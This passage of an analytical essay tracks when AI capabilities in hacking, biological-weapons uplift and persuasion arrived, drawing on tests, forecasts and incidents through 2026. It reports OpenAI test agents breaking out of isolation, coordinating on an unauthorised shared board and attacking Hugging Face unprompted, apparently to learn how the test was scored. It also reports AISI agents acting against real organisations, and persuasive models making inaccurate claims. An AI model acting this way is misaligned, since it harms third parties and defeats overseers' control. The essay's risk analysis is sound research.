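Zero Energy is a much harder test, with results from December 2026. AISI spent five months building the network with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber-defence agency, helped review the design. The designers of The Last Ones had planted a route to the goal, but *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had no planted route. The models were told only their goal, which was to gain control of the administrator's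 account in the research part of the network. They then formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Mathur adds in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped early because of an unrelated technical fault, so the table lists eleven runs for that model.

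### When AI crossed the thresholds

OpenAI's safety framework has two cyber thresholds, "High" and "Critical". The company first treated a model as High, as a precaution, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it declared GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model.

A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

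OpenAI's published evidence mostly concerns the first condition. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous model, and also used two flaws that nobody had reported. When experts directed it at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, it found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

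That is impressive, but one browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems. Irregular, an outside security company, also found limits when it tested Astra on real software and hardware in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges (GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%), 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" class. Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are at best a rough guide to difficulty.

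Zero Energy is better evidence for the second condition because the models had a general goal and no planted route. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news article, reports AISI's view that the behaviour it observed supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. AISI published that result three months after OpenAI's announcement, so a forecaster who requires outside confirmation would date the crossing to December.

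The time between reaching High and Critical capability could be shorter than the seven months between the two ratings. The High rating in February was a precaution, so the model may not have reached that level by then. The Critical rating in September followed weeks of extra testing, so Astra probably had the ability earlier.

### How the forecasts did

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had wrongly expected no model released in 2026 to solve the Zero Energy range. (The five hours in the headline was the fastest run.) AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". According to CursDeGuvernare, AISI had kept raising its forecasts during the year, but models still exceeded them.

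Extrapolating from AISI's doubling times produces a similar error. An eight-hour horizon is 30 times Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, or nearly five doublings. Starting from that model's release in September 2025, the horizon would have reached eight hours around the start of 2029 if it doubled every eight months, or in the second half of 2027 if it doubled every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview was solving all six tasks of that length by spring 2026. The comparison is rough, because success on six tasks does not establish a horizon and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the most capable model at hacking when it was released. AISI presented the doubling times as descriptions of past progress and warned against treating them as predictions.

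Hacking's early arrival supports the claim that capabilities arrive on different dates, but it doesn't show that hacking advanced independently of other capabilities. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in programming and in working without supervision. The trends are consistent with this view, since AISI calculated from METR's results that the time horizon for software tasks was doubling every 4.2 months, close to its own figure of 4.7 months for hacking.

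Hacking also suits training with verifiable rewards, because a program can check whether an attack worked. But if general progress drove much of the improvement, the surprises of 2026 were also a reason to forecast earlier dates for some other abilities.

### Who can cause harm

Criminals began using AI for cyberattacks before they had the best models. In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free tool that its developer presented as a way to test a network's security. ARTEX turns a user's instructions into tasks for several AI agents, which run on whichever outside language model the user connects. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* reports that attackers had misused it since at least August, that they needed little expertise, and that some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In one campaign they stole personal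 information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX relied mostly on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. The alert, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, attributes this to the models' capability, low cost and "lack of observable guardrails". OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds are therefore a poor guide to when this kind of harm begins. A cheap model can make an unskilled criminal competent enough to do damage long before any model can defeat a hardened network alone.

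The FBI linked another campaign to more than 2,250 organisations that use one backup service. IBTimes UK describes attempted sign-ins, whereas The Vanguard USA says the attackers gained access, so the number of break-ins could be far lower.

States also appear to use such tools, though attribution is harder. The security company CrowdStrike said a Chinese group used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. US officials suspect that hackers with links to China used it against FBI and Department of Agriculture systems. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that the FBI's own alert did not make that connection, and China denies involvement. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry. Such reports are weak evidence about what AI contributed,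 because "AI-assisted" could mean anything from a better-written email to an intrusion carried out entirely by AI.

The third source of harm is AI agents that carry out attacks without a criminal directing them. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely attackers only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised shared board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring worked, and that stealing the answers was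 secondary.

Strong hacking skills, a goal and a way out of the test environment were enough for the agents to attack Hugging Face without being asked to. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to tighten isolation and monitoring. It says that Astra was not involved and that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. However, those safeguards do not help if a developer tests its models without them.

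OpenAI later built a simulation from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one known temptation, the developer ran the test itself, and Astra could behave differently in another setting.

AISI had a similar accident the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that it ran 122 times across several models, with internet access on and some safety filters off. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering what the agents were doing. The two accidents, one at a leading developer and one at a government testing body, suggest that the problem is not limited to one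 careless laboratory.

### How fast harm follows, and what can be undone

AI hacking can cause harm within months of models becoming capable of it, because an attacker needs no laboratory, materials or factory. The Hugging Face attack came five months after OpenAI first treated a model as High and seven weeks before it declared one Critical. Criminals had also begun using ARTEX by August.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* recounts that some sceptics noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch did not lead to the predicted catastrophe. This is a fair objection to predictions of a catastrophe on release day. It is weaker evidence that the capability is harmless, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards and attackers take time to adopt new tools. The events of the following months look more like a rise in ordinary cybercrime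 and espionage than a single disaster.

Whether people can reverse the damage depends on what the attacker did. A company with good backups can restore deleted files, and a developer can repair the flaw that let the attacker in, but nobody can make stolen personal data secret again. An interrupted service can be restored, but people have to go without it in the meantime. Engadget reports that some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack, a serious problem for anyone waiting for a benefit payment. POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026) says that recovery takes months for electricity companies. Siemens Energy, which contributed the article, sells to these companies and has a reason to stress the danger.

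### The balance of attack and defence

Defenders are already using the same ability to find flaws. Astra used two previously unknown flaws during testing, and OpenAI says it is reporting them to the maintainers. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it began an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. US officials say AI is helping them find weaknesses in the electricity grid, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026).

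It is tempting to conclude that the gains to attackers and defenders cancel out. A simple model shows why they might not. Suppose that attackers have a constant chance a per day of finding a particular flaw, defenders have a constant chance d, and the repair takes R days to reach everyone after defenders find it. If the two searches are independent, the chance that the repair arrives before any attacker finds the flaw is

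P = d / (a + d) × e^(−aR).

The fraction is the chance that defenders find the flaw first. The other part is the chance that attackers still haven't found it by the time it is repaired.

| Attackers' average search | Defenders' average search | Repair time | Chance that the repair comes first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 days | 100 days | 10 days | 45% |
| 10 days | 10 days | 10 days | 18% |
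| 10 days | 10 days | 1 day | 45% |
| 100 days | 10 days | 10 days | 82% |

If AI makes both sides ten times faster at finding flaws but repairs take as long as before, the defenders' chance falls from 45% to 18%. It returns to 45% only if repairs also become ten times faster. This supports the NCSC's advice to repair exposed systems within hours instead of days. The last row gives the case for restricted release, in which defenders have the better tool before attackers do.

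The model uses invented numbers and omits important factors. Publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw was, which endangers everyone who is slow to install the fix, and some old machines cannot be fixed at all. But defenders can study their own source code, fix a flaw for all users at once, and design software carefully to remove whole classes of flaws before anyone searches for them. These advantages may favour defence in the long run, but hospitals with old equipment are still at risk in the short run.

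Restricted release also depends on keeping attackers from using the model's full cyber capability. OpenAI first gave Astra's most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access later. In OpenAI's own test of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers can try repeatedly, so this refusal rate would be poor protection by itself. OpenAI also uses separate systems to detect abuse and applies stricter limits to suspicious accounts. These safeguards sometimes block legitimate security work, which reduces defenders' head start.

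### From simulated networks to real ones

AISI's ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company network. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff to investigate and respond. One of Windows' standard protections was off, the software lacked recent updates, and OpenAI's cyber safeguards were disabled. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. A mistake in its setup also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although the models had no passwords. The result is therefore good evidence about what AI can do once it is partly inside a network, but much weaker evidence about whether it can get in from outside.

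Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, gives the same caveat in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He says the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. Evading such a team may be a different skill from finding flaws. A model that makes hundreds of attempts over 15 hours produces a lot of detectable activity, and on a staffed network somebody might disconnect it in the first hour.

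But many organisations have no such team. Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Help Net Security reports that he thinks the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", compromise some British company networks on their own. AISI describes its results as a lower bound, since a larger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could improve them. The ARTEX intrusions are further evidence that the tests may understate the risk, because attackers succeeded against real organisations with models that were cheaper and probably weaker than Astra.

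Neither the intrusions nor the range results show that AI can defeat a chosen, well-defended target. ARTEX's human operators chose its targets and could try thousands of organisations until some failed to defend themselves. The Zero Energy range had one target and no human operator, but nobody was defending the target. AISI plans to run the next version of the range from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, which would show whether the models can get in without the accidental head start. Testing whether they can stay in would also require defenders who try to remove them.

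## Help with biological weapons

By early 2025, AI systems were outscoring specialists on written virology tests. But a laboratory trial that summer found that they gave beginners little practical help, and no one is publicly known to have caused an epidemic with AI's help. In hacking, by contrast, high test scores and attacks on real organisations came within months of each other. For biology, test scores, practical help and harm therefore need separate dates, and only test scores have a clear date.

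Sceptics had a good case as recently as December 2024, when the review *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded that the available evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biology. Most of the useful evidence has appeared since.

### A risk forecast tied to one test

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, to estimate the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, reports that 59% of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

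The panel then considered thirteen things that AI might be able to do by early 2026. One was to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix failed experiments. The median expert thought the yearly risk would be five times as high if AI could do that. The panel also considered a case in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus.

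| What the experts assumed | Median yearly risk |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with two safeguards in place | 0.4% |

One safeguard was to legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The other was for AI companies to keep their models' parameters private and make the models hard to "jailbreak", or trick into dropping their restrictions. Experts expected the two together to remove about 90% of the added risk.

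The median respondent thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The researchers then checked AI's actual performance with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025. AI could probably also give strong answers to long questions about biological threats, a second ability on the list.

The experts estimated that the risk would be 1.5% a year if AI passed the test, but that figure may include more than the danger added by the score itself. Someone who expected that score after 2030, but has to imagine it in 2026, would reasonably infer that AI in general was advancing faster than expected. The experts' answers in the table may reflect this, because they attached a higher risk to passing a written test than to enabling half of all non-experts to make a virus, which is a much larger achievement. The difference between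 1.5% and 1.25% could easily be noise. Still, if o3 could pass the test but give little practical help, 1.5% is probably too high for the current risk.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* instead starts from practical ability. It supposes that AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also gives significant help in a study of attack planning. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, which the report equates to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the 0.5-percentage-point increase gives an average of about two million per epidemic, though in nearly every year there would be no deaths. The report's reviewers gave similar median figures, but every forecast was highly uncertain.

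### A trial with 153 beginners

The best evidence on practical help comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and AI models (77 people). The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology turned off. The scientists who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

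Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks in a fully equipped laboratory. Three "core" tasks represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a safe virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Nobody told the participants which methods to use. Active Site, the research non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

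| Task | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the safe virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row is the main result, which the team had chosen in advance. Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, compared with five of 76 in the other group, a difference that chance could easily produce.

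Active Site points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Ability seems to have mattered too. If success at one core task were unrelated to success at another, multiplying the success rates would give the share who completed them all, about 2% of the AI group and 1% of the internet group. The actual figures were several times higher, so the same few people tended to succeed at everything, partly because participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus. AI's effect on the average beginner may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on the most able beginners, who are the most likely to finish.

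Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. People with AI had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the team tracked.

These results are good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because the real rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks.

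The trial was easier in some ways than a real attack would be. It supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not require anyone to combine the stages into one project. But it may also have understated what AI can do, because participants had four hours of training in how to use AI, could not study at home, and had only eight weeks. A METR (2026) post by one of the trial's co-authors adds that the trial addressed only one danger, a beginner learning to do laboratory work. The trial did not test whether AI helps a team of experts design something new.

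### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The effect may have been small because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to write down. The participants' opinions fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show what a procedure looks like. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think that it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

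Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA task. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right materials but only 12 had finished the task, so most seemed to have failed at the practical work. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 had used the right materials with the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

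Newer models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they handle badly worded questions better. If good advice had put all 60 people who asked for materials on the right path, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have finished the task. That is 32%, twice the actual share. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who made the right choices despite bad advice may also have been better with their hands. But it shows that a result about 2025 models can go out of date even if laboratory work stays just as hard.

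*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) objects to the tacit-knowledge explanation more generally. It separates basic technique, which people can learn in weeks or months, from the expert judgement needed to diagnose unfamiliar failures, which takes years. It argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic technique. The trial partly supports this argument, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without AI. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, even with everything supplied, so inexperience was still a considerable barrier.

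AI helps much more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI let people with limited training perform at or above expert level. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. It also suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and notice wrong answers. If so, trials with beginners will be late to detect a danger that appears first among people with more training.

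Nobody has yet published a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models, though Active Site plans one. According to METR's post, this is difficult because developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models came out while the trial was running. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a quicker comparison of an unreleased model against internet access, using 527 teams of non-specialists across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

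### How the forecasters reacted

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions that 77 people made before the trial's results came out. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%, while generalist forecasters came closest with 8% and 16%. So although experts had been slow to expect high test scores from AI, they expected practical help from it too soon.

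Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The researchers also asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. Under that assumption, the median risk estimate was 0.7%. The fivefold gain in laboratory success little more than doubled the estimate, whereas the earlier panel had multiplied its estimate by five for a written test. The panels and the exact questions differed, so the comparison is loose.

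There is a simple reason why risk might rise more slowly than beginners' skill. These forecasts cover accidents as well as attacks, and some attackers would be trained scientists. Let b be the yearly risk from everyone except beginners, n the risk from beginners, and u the factor by which AI multiplies beginners' success. Then

yearly risk = b + u × n.

If b is 0.2% and n is 0.1%, the risk without AI is 0.3%, and a fivefold increase in n raises it to 0.7%. These numbers reproduce the forecasters' answer, though the forecasters may have reasoned differently. AI that helped trained scientists would raise b, an effect that a trial with beginners doesn't measure.

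After learning the 2025 results, forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat in 2026 and 11% in a repeat in 2030. The 2030 figure deserves little confidence, because similar forecasters had badly misjudged progress on the virology test.

### What the developers decided

Anthropic and OpenAI took precautions without waiting for the trial. Anthropic said in its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 that it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help with weapons, and it released the model with stronger safeguards. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as "High" in biology under its safety framework, without firm evidence that the system could help a beginner cause severe harm.

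Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, which found that models of that generation gave beginners only modest help. That result is compatible with Anthropic's decision, because the company was acting on a risk it could not rule out, and the trial did not rule out a 2.5-fold gain either. METR's post argues for developing safeguards before trials show they are needed, since a filter can take months to build.

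Anthropic now uses separate thresholds for known weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). According to the summary in *CB Threat Models*, a model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having reached CB-1 too, and released it with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse.

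In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below the CB-2 threshold, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic had changed the threshold from assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support to being able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model could plausibly meet the older threshold and not the newer one, in which case the capability would be given a later arrival date without any change in the model.

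For known weapons, there is a date when developers could no longer rule out the ability, but no date when anyone has shown that a beginner could do the whole job with AI. A direct demonstration would be unethical, so the second date may never exist. Forecasters will have to rely on safe substitutes such as the laboratory trial.

### A rare harm that nobody can undo

A biological attack requires someone who wants to carry it out, as well as materials, equipment and skill. AI mostly affects skill. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists terrorist groups, lone attackers and states as possible users, and reports that experts often mention Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The cult used nerve gas, a chemical weapon that cannot spread from person to person. The attack is therefore better evidence that some groups have such intent than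 that AI would have helped the cult cause an epidemic.

There are also signs that some current AI users are interested in weapons. The same article describes University of Cambridge research on the militant group Boko Haram, which used several chatbots for tasks that included designing explosives. Anthropic has blocked pathogen-related requests that seem to have come from state laboratories, according to enikos.gr's Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis. A state laboratory already has equipment and trained staff, so the trial with beginners is almost no guide to how much it would gain from AI.

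AI agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, but Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, obtained biological materials or released a pathogen. Physical work is an obstacle for AI systems, as it is for beginners.

A successful biological attack could do far more damage than most hacking, and nobody could reverse the deaths. A contagious disease keeps spreading while people develop a vaccine.

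Because major epidemics are rare, the record of harm is also a poor guide to the risk. If the yearly chance of one were 0.3%, the chance of ten years without one would be 0.997¹⁰, or about 97%. At 1.5% a year it would still be about 86%. Ten years without one would therefore be weak evidence for the lower rate over the higher, even though the higher is five times as large. Forecasters could check their predictions about hacking against real attacks within months, but for biology they have to depend on tests, trials and judgement, which have so far disagreed.

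Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times in September 2026 that within a year he expected alarm over AI's biological capabilities, similar to the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview's hacking, and "potentially" a serious incident. A year without such an incident would not refute him, since he offered it only as a possibility.

Governments have begun to adopt measures similar to those in the forecasting study. In November 2026, Homeland Security News Wire listed a report in the journal *Science* that the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. The study's experts had assumed mandatory screening in all major economies, so rules in one country may achieve less. Screening could also become less effective as AI improves. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have outperformed the median expert on a test of evading such screening.

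### Biological design tools

Chatbots learn mainly from text, so their most obvious danger in biology is that they explain existing knowledge to people who lack it. Biological design tools learn from data such as DNA sequences and protein structures, and propose new sequences or molecules. Their most likely users are trained scientists, who can judge which of these are worth making. Design tools are therefore more relevant than chatbots to novel weapons, and less relevant to known ones.

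These tools have already produced working viruses. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports an August 2026 announcement by Stanford University and the Arc Institute, whose researchers used two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write complete genomes. Sixteen of the designs became bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and killed *E. coli*. Designing a virus that could cause a human epidemic would be much harder. It would have to get past the immune system and spread between people, and nobody could safely test a design for that the way the researchers tested theirs on bacteria.

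According to enikos.gr, the Stanford biologist Drew Endy considers the present effect of models such as Claude on biological risk "relatively limited", but thinks this could change as models built for biology improve. He and Anthropic may not disagree much, since Anthropic's thresholds concern what a model could do without safeguards.

Design tools will probably reach a dangerous level at a different time from general AI models. General models improve largely through more computing power and more data of many kinds. A fairly small biological model can do well with detailed data on the right subject, so a new set of laboratory measurements could bring sudden progress, and the lack of one could stall it. Because a small model also costs less to build, a university group could reach a dangerous level with a model that the big AI companies don't monitor and their safety frameworks don't cover.

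Design tools are also the best support for Transformer's prediction that the first society-wide dangers will come from narrow systems. A model that writes genomes but cannot hold a conversation is very narrow, and its progress would hardly affect an index built from mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

The two schedules are partly linked, however. A general model can operate other software, so it could run a design tool for somebody who didn't know how to use it and explain the results. Hong and colleagues give tools of this kind as one reason not to treat their trial as a worst case. If that combination worked well, a design tool once useful only to specialists could become useful to many more people as soon as a better chatbot came out, even if the tool itself had not improved.

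## Persuasion

On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted on X that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". The post, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces, adds that this could have "some very strange outcomes". Altman expected the two abilities to arrive at different times, but he gave no year and did not define superhuman persuasion. Researchers have since tested AI's ability to persuade far more directly than its ability to help with weapons, because they can ask volunteers to argue with a chatbot but not to make a pathogen.

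### AI against expert persuaders

The most demanding test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from researchers at Oxford, AISI and other institutions. The study covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026.

In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

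| Persuader | Who took part | Shift in opinion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random laypeople | 132 online survey workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, typically with about 10,000 past conversations | 6.9 points |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 international semi-finalists or better, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
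| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after practice against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | Six leading models | About 13 points |

The human debaters had strong incentives and plenty of help. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coached round, they spent another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their average was only one point higher after coaching, a difference that could be chance, and was still 4.1 points below the AI's.

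The fourth experiment used real money. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence. However, a decision about £1 is weak evidence about larger gifts or how someone will vote.

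These results support Altman's prediction if superhuman persuasion means outperforming experts in a short written conversation. They don't show that AI can talk anyone into anything. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, only 48% supported it after talking to the AI, though this was higher than the 24% to 34% for those who talked to the different groups of humans.

The AI's lead also came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it only tied with the coached debaters. That makes little difference to written campaigns, because campaigners have no reason to slow their AI down. But in a spoken conversation, where neither side can talk that fast, much of the advantage might disappear.

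### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and much larger study, explains why speed helps. It tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues.

| Change to the model | Gain in persuasive effect |
| --- | --- |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 points |
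| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different later training | 3.5 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Information about the person | 0.4 points |

Tailoring arguments to each person had the smallest effect, though many people had feared that AI would persuade this way. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. In the later study with expert persuaders, the average number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of conversations. Neither study varied the number of claims while holding everything else constant, so the number of claims may not be the whole explanation.

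In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, against an average of 16%. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Falsehoods did not seem to be what persuaded people, because telling a model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. A model that has to produce dozens of claims may run out of good ones. People were also poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that it had lied.

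Persuasive ability does not require a leading model. In the 2025 study, the researchers paired a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a second model trained to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A group with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive system that no large developer controls. Because the training method matters so much, a forecast based on model size or general ability could miss a sudden improvement in persuasion.

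Changing someone's opinion may be a different ability from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Telling the AI to provide facts about the issue was among the best instructions for changing opinions but the worst of eight for producing signatures. AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, and produced signatures mainly among those who did.

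The paper found no correlation between the two effects. This is weak evidence that they are unrelated, because one experiment had only 15 conditions and the other had eight. Still, a test that measures only opinions could give the wrong date for AI's ability to mobilise supporters.

### How long the effect lasts

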